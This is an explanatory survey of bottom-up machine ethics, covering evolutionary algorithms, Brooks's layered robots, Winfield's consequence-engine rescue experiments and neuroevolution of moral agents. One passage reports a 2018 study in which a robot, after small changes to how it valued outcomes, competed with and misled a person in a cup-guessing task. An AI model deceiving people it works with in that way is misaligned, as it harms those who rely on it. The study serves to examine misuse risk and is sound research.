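# Behaviour-based and evolutionary approaches to machine morality, and the many moralities they can produce

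## Building morality from the bottom up

Machine ethics, also called artificial morality, machine morality or computational ethics, is the attempt to build computers and robots that behave in morally acceptable ways. Its central notion is the artificial moral agent, a machine built to act, or to be able to act, on moral considerations. Philosophers dispute whether any machine is a moral agent in the full sense, but engineers can leave that question open for a while, because a hospital robot that respects patients' wishes is useful whether or not it has an inner life.

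Some researchers try to build moral machines without choosing an ethical theory and programming it in. They assemble robots from simple reactions, evolve the networks that control them, or let populations of simulated agents compete and reproduce, then check whether anything like honesty, helpfulness or fairness has appeared.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The standard division of these strategies comes from *Artificial Morality* (2005), in which the philosopher Colin Allen, with Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, discussed three families of approach and the different criteria of success that suit each.

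A top-down approach builds an explicit ethical theory or set of rules into the machine, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule, or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and the machine uses it to evaluate each possible action. A bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour arise through evolution, learning or tuning, without starting from an explicit ethical theory. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, described any goal of such an approach as an ideal that the process has to discover. The designers set up an environment in which an agent tries out courses of action and receives rewards for praiseworthy ones.

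Hybrids combine top-down and bottom-up methods. In an interview for *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said he wanted them because people have no higher principle that settles every conflict between duties, consequences and character. People often have to react with little time for questions, then return to them afterwards, hoping to react better next time. On this view, moral agency mixes top-down and bottom-up processes, often on different time scales. Allen thought engineers were a long way from building anything so sophisticated.

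Rules work well where designers can foresee the situations a machine will face. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can anticipate a patient refusing medication and program the response directly. Difficulties arise when the machine faces situations that nobody foresaw and needs a general theory to work out what to do.

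A robot built on a utilitarian theory must choose the action with the best total consequences. It has to list its possible actions, predict how each will affect everyone involved (including how they will react), and add up the gains and losses on a common scale. It will usually lack some of the information. The prediction could also go on indefinitely, since consequences have further consequences and the time spent calculating has consequences too. Wallach lists this computational looping among the obstacles to top-down design, along with weighing values and conflicts between rules. Asimov's laws illustrate such conflicts. They forbid a robot to injure a human being and require it to obey human commands unless obedience would cause injury. But a robot surgeon has to cut its patient, and a robot with two owners may receive contradictory orders. To apply the laws sensibly, a robot would need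 many exceptions and considerable knowledge of human motives.

Wallach and Allen concluded in their book *Moral Machines* that top-down theorising was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". The philosopher Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought this too pessimistic and offered as a counterexample a program by two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya. They started from judgments that people in very different populations share about trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it and kills one. These judgments fit the principle of double effect, roughly that one may cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as a means. They wrote the principle as a logic program, which can give reasons for its choices that people understand. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches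 in machine ethics* goes further and recommends top-down design wherever the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. Wallach himself had allowed that a single theory may be adequate within one domain, such as medical ethics or finance.

The replies are persuasive for machines with narrow jobs. The case against top-down control remains persuasive for a general-purpose machine that must apply a whole theory quickly, but even there it does not directly support the bottom-up approach. Wallach left open whether anyone could develop complex moral faculties from the bottom up.

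### How evolution produces a disposition

*Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* explains that mutations supply the raw material of evolution, and that natural selection is the sum of the differences in survival and reproduction among organisms. An evolutionary algorithm runs a similar process on a computer. Suppose an engineer wants a controller for a small robot that gathers food tokens. She starts with a hundred controllers whose settings are random numbers. She runs each one for two minutes and counts the tokens it brings home, and that count is its fitness. She discards the eighty lowest scorers and makes five copies of each of the remaining twenty, with a few numbers changed at random so that the new controllers differ slightly from their parents. She then repeats the process, perhaps several hundred times.

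The method needs only variation, scoring, selection and inheritance. The engineer does not have to know what a good controller looks like, as long as she can score the candidates.

In many experiments the controller is an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. A network with a single unit is enough for an illustration. Let *s* be a robot's own store of food and *n* the need of its neighbour, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the robot share its food whenever

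w₁*s* + w₂*n* > 1.

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, a robot with a full store shares with a neighbour in the greatest need (0.5 + 1 = 1.5) and keeps its food when the neighbour needs nothing (0.5). A mutation that cuts w₂ to 0.2 produces a robot that never shares, because the total cannot exceed 0.7.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including circumstances not yet met. The sharing robot has such a tendency: even if nobody has tested it with a store of 0.4 beside a neighbour whose need is 0.9, its weights already determine what it will do there (0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so it shares). In a network with hundreds of weights, the tendency may not correspond to any single number, and researchers have to find it by watching the robot in many situations.

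Learning changes one agent during its lifetime, for example by adjusting its weights after each success or failure. Evolution changes the make-up of a population over generations, and can do so even if each individual's weights stay fixed for life. In animals the two processes are largely separate. Levy points out in *What Makes Us Moral?* that a person's genes stay the same while the person changes, so children do not genetically inherit what their parents acquired in life. The separation is weaker in software, because a programmer can copy learned weights straight into the next machine. Wallach suggested that transferring software in this way might save engineers from having to educate every system individually.

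The fitness score is harder to get right than the evolutionary loop. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral" or of the just, and remarked that greed may be essential to evolution. An experimenter could have judges award points for kind acts, but the judges' moral opinions would then steer the process, making the approach less bottom-up than it looks. She could instead score something morally neutral, such as food gathered, and see whether kindness evolves because it raises the score. Somebody would then have to judge after the run whether the surviving agents had turned out well.

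### Origins of the idea

Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in animals and machines), presented an early design to a New York conference in September 1952. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, he imagined machines that seek out opponents for a game such as chess and try to win. He called a machine "virtuous" if its wiring allowed only legal moves, and "moral" if its makers had programmed the rules into it. He was most interested in a machine he called "ethical", which begins without rules and plays against opponents who quit when it makes an illegal move, so that it gradually works out the rules. It can learn Go or any other game its society plays, but it can hold every rule only tentatively, and an opponent who cheats consistently will teach it that cheating is allowed.

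McCulloch's moral machine was essentially top-down and his ethical machine bottom-up, though those labels became standard only half a century later. He also argued that a circuit of six nerve cells could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so its values would have no common scale and there would be no highest good. The ethical machine learns but does not evolve. McCulloch brings in evolution at the end of the paper, where he proposes to regard human beings as the product of a long line of robots, each the offspring of simpler ones. He built none of this, and he warned that his analysis covered a society of only two.

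The political scientist Robert Axelrod supplied an experimental method. For the tournaments behind *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he asked experts in decision theory and game theory to submit programs that would play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators would. Overfishing has the same structure. When the game is repeated, a program can respond to what its partner did earlier, and the reciprocating program tit-for-tat did well. Axelrod then turned the results into an evolutionary simulation, in which more successful programs took a larger share of the population. In later work he let the strategies mutate.

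Danielson brought this method into moral philosophy with his book *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992), in which he looked for agents that could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, which is impossible for rational players according to game theory. In an encyclopedia article also titled *Artificial Morality*, he separated two reasons for doing such work. Artificial moral engineering aims to build machines that behave well, by any mechanism that works. Artificial moral science uses machines to understand morality, so its models also have to be realistic. Danielson notes that a program might be as effective in ethics as the computer Deep Blue was in chess and still shed no light on how people think about right and wrong. His example of the scientific kind is Peter Kollock, who modelled people as cooperating because they see a dilemma as a more benign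 game, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, and then tested the model on human subjects. An experiment with evolved robots can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

### How much of machine ethics is evolutionary

Nobody seems to have a good figure for the share of machine ethics work that is evolutionary, partly because surveyors of the field leave this work out. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. They excluded simulations that show how ethics emerges, such as the use of an evolutionary algorithm without any validation. The exclusion is sensible in a survey of machines meant for use, but it removes much of the evolutionary literature. Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, still name top-down programming, bottom-up learning and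 hybrids as the main kinds of model. They selected 13 papers for their conceptual and ethical arguments and gave technical implementations low priority, so their survey doesn't provide a figure either.

Both surveys show that "bottom-up" now mostly suggests learning from data. Evolution was already marginal at an early meeting of the field, a 2005 symposium held by the AI research association AAAI. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a researcher whose paper the reviewers had rejected complains that every paper there on implementation relied on logic, except one that trained a neural network on examples. The researcher was an interested party, but the complaint is specific enough to check. Some of the relevant research also appears under other headings, such as evolutionary game theory and artificial life (the study of living processes through simulated or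 built systems that reproduce, vary and compete).

### Many stable patterns, and a doubt about agency

A population can evolve many different patterns of conduct. A pattern tends to last when it is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by switching to another available strategy. Danielson points out that the iterated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, and he describes each as a feasible moral norm. Universal defection is among them, since a lone cooperator among defectors only loses. Tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournament therefore shows that the strategy is rational to play if enough others play it, but not that it is the best way to live.

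Researchers who let agents evolve should therefore expect different environments, and sometimes different runs in the same environment, to produce different evolved moralities, meaning patterns of social dispositions that have become stable in an evolved population. These may or may not be moralities in the full sense. Fitness measures only success, so someone has to judge which of these outcomes are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* makes a similar distinction for human beings, treating the causal explanation of moral behaviour and the justification of moral claims as very different projects.

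A pattern that suits its environment may also fall short of moral agency. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) deliberately postponed the question of whether artificial agents could be moral agents and asked only how to get them to act as if they were. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. Postponing the question is reasonable for engineers who need a safe machine soon, but it does not help with an evolved population, where the claim is often that morality itself has appeared.

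The sharing robot illustrates the difficulty. Its behaviour changes when its neighbour's need changes, as one would hope. But its w₂ is high only because ancestors with a high w₂ gathered more food, perhaps because the neighbours they fed later fed them. If the neighbours had never returned the favour, selection would have lowered w₂, even though their need would have been just as great. Many philosophers require a moral agent to act differently when the morally relevant facts differ, and to do so because they differ. The robot meets the first condition, and the dispute is over whether anything in its history or wiring could meet the second.

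## Behaviour-based robots built from layered reactions

A robot can respond to someone's need without evolving or learning if an engineer writes the response by hand, as in behaviour-based robotics. A behaviour-based robot runs several simple sense-and-act processes in parallel and keeps no central model of the world. The engineer writes these reactions and hopes they will interact to produce sensible conduct, so the program contains no ethical theory. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the best-known design in the mid-1980s for robots that could cope with offices and corridors. Interest in moral uses came later.

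### How the layers work

Earlier mobile robots worked in stages. Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned inside the model and then carried out the plan. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) complained that such robots were excruciatingly slow, even with the largest computers available and in rooms that researchers had prepared for them. During Shakey's tests, a person called the "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Engineers must also build every stage before such a robot can do anything, and changing one stage may force changes in those next to it.

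Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, starting with level 0, where the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it wanders about without hitting things, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Later levels include map-making, and at level 7 the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Engineers first build a complete controller for level 0, debug it and never alter it. They then add a layer that reads some of level 0's signals and can overwrite others, while level 0 keeps running underneath. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because the higher layers subsume the roles of the lower ones.

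Each layer is a small network of modules, which are simple machines with a few internal states and a little memory. The modules send one another messages over fixed wires. They share no memory, and messages often get lost. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by suppression or by inhibition. In suppression, its wire joins the input of a lower module, and a message arriving there replaces the usual input. In inhibition, its wire joins a lower module's output, and a message arriving there blocks the output without replacing it. Both effects wear off, so a higher layer keeps control only while it keeps sending messages. In the version that Brooks (1990) described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, they last two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of his robots.

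In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer, level 0, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. It added up the forces and moved the robot if the total was large enough, and a separate reflex stopped the robot when something stood directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. Level 1 produced a random heading every ten seconds or so, combined it with the repulsive force and replaced level 0's command with the result. Level 2 picked out a distant spot and suppressed the random headings while the robot travelled there. Allen detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached the spot. Sometimes a faulty sonar reading put the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the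 push of the wall. A module that detected idleness then started a new search. In several hours of running, the robot hit nothing, though Brooks conceded that the moving obstacles "have, however, been careful to move slowly".

If a higher layer fails or takes too long to produce a result, the lower layers still control the robot sensibly, though less competently. This makes the robot safer in a hospital, where a failure in the delivery software should not make it drive into a patient's bed.

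Herbert, a later robot by Brooks's student Jon Connell, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. Its parts sent no messages to one another. The can-finder lined the robot up with a can, and the arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. It picked up cans over a hundred times while keeping no information for longer than three seconds. Herbert had no internal signal for whose can it was taking, or for tidying up or stealing, which is how an onlooker would naturally describe its behaviour.

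### The world as its own model

Brooks explained Herbert's success by saying that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough has little need for an internal copy. If a chair has moved in the last minute, the robot's sonar can detect where it is now, while a stored map would still show its old position.

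Brooks gave two reasons why intelligence needs a body. First, engineers who work only in simulation can persuade themselves that the simulated senses are realistic, while a physical robot exposes the mistake at once. Second, he thought internal signals acquire meaning only through continuing contact with the world. Without that contact, he wrote, "Everything is random symbols."

His robots also do nothing that resembles deliberation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective on his work, includes his remark about such a creature that "There are no choices to be made", because the state of the world largely determines its action. The designer, however, still made choices in wiring it.

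### Blending instead of overriding

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dealt with competing behaviours differently. In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (1989), he gave each behaviour, which he called a motor schema, the job of producing an arrow (a vector) with a direction and a strength. The robot multiplies each arrow by a fixed number, its gain, and adds up the results:

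**v** = g₁**v**₁ + g₂**v**₂ + g₃**v**₃ + …

The robot then moves along **v**. One schema, for example, steers it around obstacles. Let *d* be the distance to the centre of an obstacle, *R* the obstacle's radius with a safety margin, and *S* the distance at which the robot begins to react. The push away from the obstacle is zero when *d* is greater than *S*, grows in proportion to (*S* − *d*)/(*S* − *R*) as the robot comes closer, and becomes infinite at *R*. The path therefore bends more sharply as the robot nears the obstacle.

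In subsumption, a higher layer replaces the command of a lower one, whereas with motor schemas every active behaviour contributes to every movement. The contrast isn't complete, because Brooks also used vector sums within his layers, as in the wandering of his robot Allen. When behaviours disagree about where to go, motor schemas produce a compromise, which suits goals that can share a path, such as keeping clear of the walls while heading for a door, but not goals in different places, such as reaching two people in different rooms.

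### A cry during a delivery

A care robot could have three layers. The bottom layer avoids obstacles. Above it, the delivery layer steers towards the next patient who is due medicine. On top, the cry layer works out the direction of a sound from the difference in when it reaches two microphones, then steers towards the sound. Brooks's tiny robot Squirt already located noises in this way, and the layer that sent it towards them suppressed a lower layer that kept it in dark corners.

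The robot is carrying a painkiller to Mr Ellis, at the east end of a corridor, when Mrs Shah cries out at the west end. The cry layer begins sending headings, which suppress those of the delivery layer, and the robot turns round. The delivery layer keeps computing a route to Mr Ellis, but its commands no longer reach the wheels. The obstacle layer still works, so the robot steers around a trolley on the way. If Mrs Shah is lying on the floor, the robot stops short of her, because that layer treats her as an obstacle, like the trolley.

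Suppose Mrs Shah falls silent while the robot is on its way. Under the 1990 timing rules, the delivery layer regains control of the wheels in about a tenth of a second, and the robot heads east again. She may have stopped because a nurse has arrived or because she has lost consciousness. The designer can add a timer that keeps the robot on course after the sound ends, as Brooks did with Squirt, but must then decide how long it should run. Thirty seconds may be too short to reach Mrs Shah, but ten minutes could leave Mr Ellis in pain because of a false alarm.

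If the designer swaps the upper two layers, the robot continues east, gives Mr Ellis his tablet, and only then responds to the cry. But if Mrs Shah has fallen silent by then, the robot never goes to her, because it keeps no record of her call.

Neither order is right in every case. Putting the cry layer on top seems better when the medicine is a routine painkiller and the caller may have fallen. Putting the delivery layer on top seems better when the medicine is urgent. It also seems better when the caller is a resident with dementia who calls out for most of the day, because the cry layer could then stop everyone else's medicine from arriving. The designer decides in advance which layer suppresses the other. This is a judgment about whose needs come first, although it looks like any other connection on the wiring diagram. She could add a switch for urgent medicine and another for residents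 who call constantly, but she would soon be writing exceptions like those that made Asimov's laws hard to apply.

No layer represents what is good for either patient. The delivery layer stores a room number, and the cry layer stores the direction of a cry. The robot detects Mrs Shah's fall only as a sound, so a similar scream from a television would have the same effect. The robot may still do the right thing most of the time, but only because cries and trouble usually go together.

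The designer would still have to make this choice under Arkin's method. Suppose the delivery and the cry pull with the same constant strength. If the patients are at opposite ends of the corridor, the two arrows cancel and the robot stops where it is. If they are due north and due east across an open hall, at equal distances, the robot heads north-east and stops halfway between them, where the pulls cancel. A somewhat larger gain for the cry breaks the deadlock, but if the robot's speed is proportional to the length of the combined arrow, a gain of 1.1 against 1 sends it down the corridor towards Mrs Shah at only a tenth of its normal delivery speed. To get a brisk response, the designer has to make the cry's gain much larger, which means deciding that one patient outranks the other.

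### What a body might add to morality

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen suggested that an artificial moral agent might need more than the ability to reason about right and wrong. It could also need emotions, social skills and the understanding that comes from having a body among other people. Much of what matters morally in an encounter is never put into words, such as a wince that gives a carer a reason to stop.

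Their examples included social robots such as Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s. Kismet had movable eyebrows, ears and lips. It used the pitch patterns of a voice to classify speech as praise, prohibition, a call for attention or soothing, without recognising the words, and changed its expression to match. When a person leaned in too close, it drew back, and people tended to give it more room. These few reactions were enough to keep up a recognisable social exchange with someone who had never used the robot before.

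This is good evidence that bodies and faces help machines to cooperate with people, but the evidence about morality is weaker. Kismet reacted only to tone, so warm praise for a cruel act would have produced the same cheerful face as praise for a kind one. The interaction also depended heavily on the people, who read intentions into the movements of its eyebrows. Brooks would have accepted this, since he held that "Intelligence is in the eye of the observer." The same standard is much less attractive for kindness, because a convincing face might hide indifference.

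The general claim that intelligence needs a body also met resistance. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for artificial intelligence research, even for researchers who want complete agents in real environments. He noted that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise. His point also applies to ethics, since a program that ranks patients for kidney transplants handles morally important facts without a body. A body seems essential for a machine that lifts, feeds or comforts people, but it is hard to see why every moral machine would need one.

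### Kirsh's objection

Brooks had suggested that about 97 per cent of human activity might need no concepts, only control mechanisms like those of insects. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) examined how far Brooks's method could go, and agreed that such mechanisms could do a startling amount. He gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which a player can complete without planning because the pieces and gaps supply enough information at each step and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh called such behaviour situation-determined.

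He argued that it breaks down when a task depends on something the agent cannot currently perceive. His first example is activities involving other agents, which often require predicting what the others will do. He also lists taking precautions against distant dangers and following advice, which usually comes from a point of view other than one's own. He imagines hearing that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, so that he expects to see someone on crutches and recognises the friend from far off. With the care robot, a nurse could not simply tell it that Mrs Shah has been dizzy since starting her new tablets, and someone would have to build a layer to handle dizziness.

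Kirsh used "concept" to mean, roughly, the capacity to find what several things have in common, to consider that other things may have it too, and to combine it with further ideas, including ideas about what has not happened. In one of his examples, a moral one, a child may refuse to hit a dog because it would hurt the dog, although she cannot see the dog's capacity to be hurt. She is responding to something she understands about dogs in general. A robot with a layer that inhibits striking anything that yelps would treat many dogs well, but the layer would not stop it from hitting a dog that suffered quietly.

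Kirsh also objected to fixed rankings. He pictured a household robot that opens the refrigerator and lets the contents and the strength of its needs determine what it takes, so that thirst, for example, outranks appearance but is outranked by serious hunger. This works with a few needs, but he thought no simple ranking would work with many, because a person deciding about lunch weighs taste, comfort, diet and much else at once, and may skip breakfast for a better meal later. The care robot has the same problem. It can rank cries above deliveries, but it cannot weigh ten more minutes of Mr Ellis's pain against the chance that Mrs Shah has broken a hip. Kirsh concluded that an agent with many desires has to represent them in order to reason about them.

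Brooks had answered objections of this kind in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, under the heading "But It Can't Do X". Nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, he wrote, and it is unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying only because it does not play chess. Supporters of symbolic reasoning had been allowed to solve their problems one at a time, and he asked to be allowed the same.

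Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, insects appeared 450 million years ago and human beings in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Since evolution spent so much longer on moving and sensing than on reasoning, he inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense. He recognised that the dates also fit the opposite explanation, that symbols were the great invention and sped up progress. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his.

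By 1991 Brooks was firmer. Some colleagues suspected that he privately accepted the need for a hybrid of reactions and reasoning and was overstating his case to win people over. He denied it and said the new approach could be extended to "cover the whole story", though he called this an empirical question. The best support in his own work is his robot Toto, which formed a map out of many small behaviours, each standing for one landmark and linked to its neighbours, and navigated without a central record. Many people had assumed that such a system could not make maps. The title of a later paper, *From earwigs to humans* (1997), seems to take up Kirsh's challenge directly. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, however, Brooks admitted that nothing built by then came close to the hopes many people had for the field.

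On the narrower question of moral conduct, Kirsh has the stronger argument. Brooks's examples concern walking, navigating and grasping, where a robot can sense the relevant facts directly. It can also sense some moral facts, such as that a person is crying. But it cannot directly sense a silent patient's need, a promise made yesterday or a harm that will appear only tomorrow, and Toto's landmarks offer little help with these. Brooks could reply that nobody has proved that more layers would fail, but he could not point to a robot that had succeeded. In 1990 he still listed combining more than a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem, along with constructing behaviours automatically. Evolving the controllers is one way to attempt automatic construction.

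### Robots that simulate the consequences

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory kept reactive control and added limited prediction. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a wheeled robot a few centimetres wide a "consequence engine", a simulator that modelled the robot, its surroundings and any other moving robots nearby. Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty possible movements, each ten seconds ahead. It then scored how dangerous each outcome would be for the robot and for a second robot that stood in for a human.

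The robot chose its movements by a short rule. If every possible movement left the "human" equally safe, it picked one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the movement with the least bad outcome for the human, even at some risk to itself.

The arena contained a danger zone representing a hole in the ground. When the robot was alone, it travelled to its goal and avoided the hole. In the next trials, a stand-in for a human headed straight for the hole. The simulator predicted the fall, and the robot left its route and drove into the stand-in's path. The stand-in could avoid collisions but had no information about the hole, so it turned away from the robot and was saved. The rescue worked reliably. Unlike the three-layer care robot, this robot contains a number that represents harm to somebody else. The designers decided what counted as harm and how much, and the robot calculated which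 movement would prevent it.

Then the researchers sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. The robot sometimes rescued one, and in a few runs it rescued both. In 14 of the 33 runs it rescued neither, because it kept turning from one to the other until both had gone in. It recalculated from scratch every half second and kept no record of which stand-in it had been heading for, so a small change in their positions could reverse its choice. A rule that made it stick to its first choice would probably have saved more of them, but would have caused trouble whenever the situation really changed. The timer in the care robot poses the same problem.

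Winfield called the machine an "ethical zombie" because it has no choice about how it behaves. The experiments were not designed to answer whether reactive helping of this sort can count as moral, which is a question for philosophers. They do show that a very simple robot can predict another agent's movements well enough to protect it, a modest success with the first item on Kirsh's list. However, the other agent was a robot with a simple controller in an almost empty arena, and people are harder to simulate.

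Brooks had already criticised hybrids of reaction and reasoning, including Arkin's later work. He thought they suffered from the horizon effect, in which adding a reactive part improves performance a little but only pushes the limits of the reasoning part somewhat further into the future. Winfield's robot has a horizon of ten seconds. That is long enough to predict that someone will fall into a hole, but far too short to show that a missed dose of insulin will matter by the evening. A longer simulation would have to predict far more about people than where they are walking.

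Vanderelst and Winfield applied the idea to a humanoid robot, the NAO, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2018). They gave it priorities modelled on Asimov's laws and used a second NAO to play the human. In four experiments, a separate ethical layer simulated the available actions and overrode the ordinary controller when necessary, which kept the "human" from harm in simple situations. The control is layered in Brooks's style, but the top layer contains explicit rules about people.

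Their companion paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), tested how easily the robot's good behaviour could be changed. A person had to guess which of two cups hid a ball, while the robot knew the answer and could predict the consequences of a wrong guess. The original robot helped the person choose correctly. After small changes to how it valued outcomes, the same robot competed with the person, and then misled them. The same ability to foresee harm could be used to prevent it or to cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone could not prevent misuse and that laws would be necessary. The care robot suggests on paper that the moral content lies in the priorities and values the designer sets, and that she can reverse it with very little effort. This result confirms both points in a working machine.

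These small laboratory studies, in which one robot rescued another, seem to have few successors. Behaviour-based robots with an explicitly moral purpose are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, so the experimental evidence still comes largely from these studies.

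## Evolving neural networks into moral dispositions

The designer of a layered care robot must specify by hand whose needs come first. Neuroevolution leaves such decisions to an evolutionary algorithm, which sets the weights of a neural network and sometimes its connections. Between 2014 and 2017, the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed evolving moral agents this way and regarding the dispositions that emerged as virtues. They carried out only a small part of this proposal.

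### From a list of numbers to a network

Evolution here acts on a genome, a list of numbers that completely specifies a network. Suppose a network has three inputs, two hidden (middle-layer) units and one output unit, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. It has 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 connections. The hidden and output units each also have a threshold that their total input must exceed before they respond, so the genome has eleven numbers, one for each connection and threshold. The researcher fixes their order once, and a short program copies each number into its place in the network.

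The network then controls a robot or a simulated agent, or answers a set of test cases, and receives a score. Because a poor network may score well by chance, researchers usually average several trials, which take up most of the computing time. With 150 networks, 20 trials each and 100 generations, the computer runs 300,000 trials.

Supervised learning, the usual way of training a network, needs the right answer for every example so that the program can adjust each weight to reduce the error, whereas evolution needs only an overall score at the end. This suits social conduct, where nobody may know the right move at each moment but anyone can count the surviving agents. The drawback is that a single score doesn't show which parts of the behaviour contributed to it.

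To select parents, the researcher may keep the top fifth of the population, as with the food-gathering controllers, or repeatedly draw three networks at random and make the best of each three a parent until there are enough. Harsh selection improves scores quickly, but it soon fills the population with near-copies of one network, leaving little variety to select from. Many researchers also copy the best network unchanged into the next generation, so that it isn't lost to a harmful mutation.

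Crossover makes a child from two parents by taking the number at each position in the list from one parent or the other at random. If the parents' first four numbers are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.4, −0.6), a child might begin (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.6). This can produce a bad network, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. For example, two parents may compute the same function with their two hidden units in opposite order, and their child can then inherit two copies of one unit and none of the other.

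Mutation then changes a few of the child's numbers, and the next round of scoring begins.

### How NEAT evolves the wiring

In this basic procedure, the researcher has to choose the wiring in advance. A network with too few hidden units cannot represent the desired behaviour, and too many make the search slow. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, published NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), a method that evolves the wiring along with the weights.

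A NEAT genome lists the network's units and connections. The entry for each connection records its start, end, weight and serial number, and whether it is switched on. The population starts with the simplest possible networks, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs. Two kinds of mutation then add structure. One joins two unconnected units. The other inserts a new unit into an existing connection. The program switches the old connection off, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The enlarged network therefore behaves almost as it did before, and later mutations can adjust the new connections so that the extra unit becomes useful.

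The serial numbers let crossover combine networks with quite different wiring without scrambling their parts. Whenever a new connection appears, the program gives it the next number, and descendants keep that number. When two networks mate, the program matches their connections by number and takes each matching one from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

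A new structure usually lowers a network's score at first, because its weights are still untuned, and ordinary selection would remove it within a generation or two. NEAT protects it by grouping similar networks into species. It measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where *E* counts the unmatched connections at the end of the list (those newer than anything in the other genome), *D* counts the unmatched ones in the middle, *N* is the number of connections in the larger genome, *W* is the average difference in weight between matching connections, and the three constants set how much each part matters. Networks whose distance is below a threshold belong to the same species.

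NEAT then divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species. Say a population of 45 contains a species of 40 networks that score 10 on average and a new species of five that score 8. After the division, the first species' scores total 10 and the new one's total 8. NEAT assigns places in the next generation in proportion to these totals, so the first species gets 25 places and the new one gets 20, although its members score lower. The five new networks compete mainly with one another while their weights improve.

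### Howard and Muntean's moral agent

Howard and Muntean first presented their idea at a conference on robots and philosophy in Aarhus. *Artificial moral agents: creative, autonomous and social* (Muntean and Howard, 2014) described a Genetic(-inspired) Autonomous Moral Agent, or GAMA, which combines a version of virtue ethics adapted to machines with a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm of the kind described above) to implement it. Virtue ethics is the tradition, going back to Aristotle, that puts a person's character before rules or consequences. Howard and Muntean chose it because a virtuous person builds her character over time, and they thought a highly autonomous machine would need something similar.

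In the model, rules can form the initial population from which evolution starts, or act as corrections later, but they are not the main structure of the algorithm. The agent would be social in the sense that its best candidate actions compete with one another. The model was "only prospective at this stage", and its authors' summary describes no experiment.

The later papers replaced the competing actions with networks that learn from data. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016), the agent starts with a set of dispositional traits and moral data that describe how people typically behave. It learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, given some background knowledge. In a new situation, it should predict a behaviour consistent with the examples it has seen. Muntean and Howard thought neuroevolution was the computational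 tool that fitted the model.

The fullest statement of this approach is Howard and Muntean's *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017). Their agent takes in records of what human actors did and sorts the behaviour according to moral patterns in the records. If a record mentions someone's intention, the agent treats it as more data, and nothing inside the agent corresponds to it. The learning is supervised, so the examples come with their answers. Howard and Muntean set aside other kinds of machine learning, which they considered equally promising.

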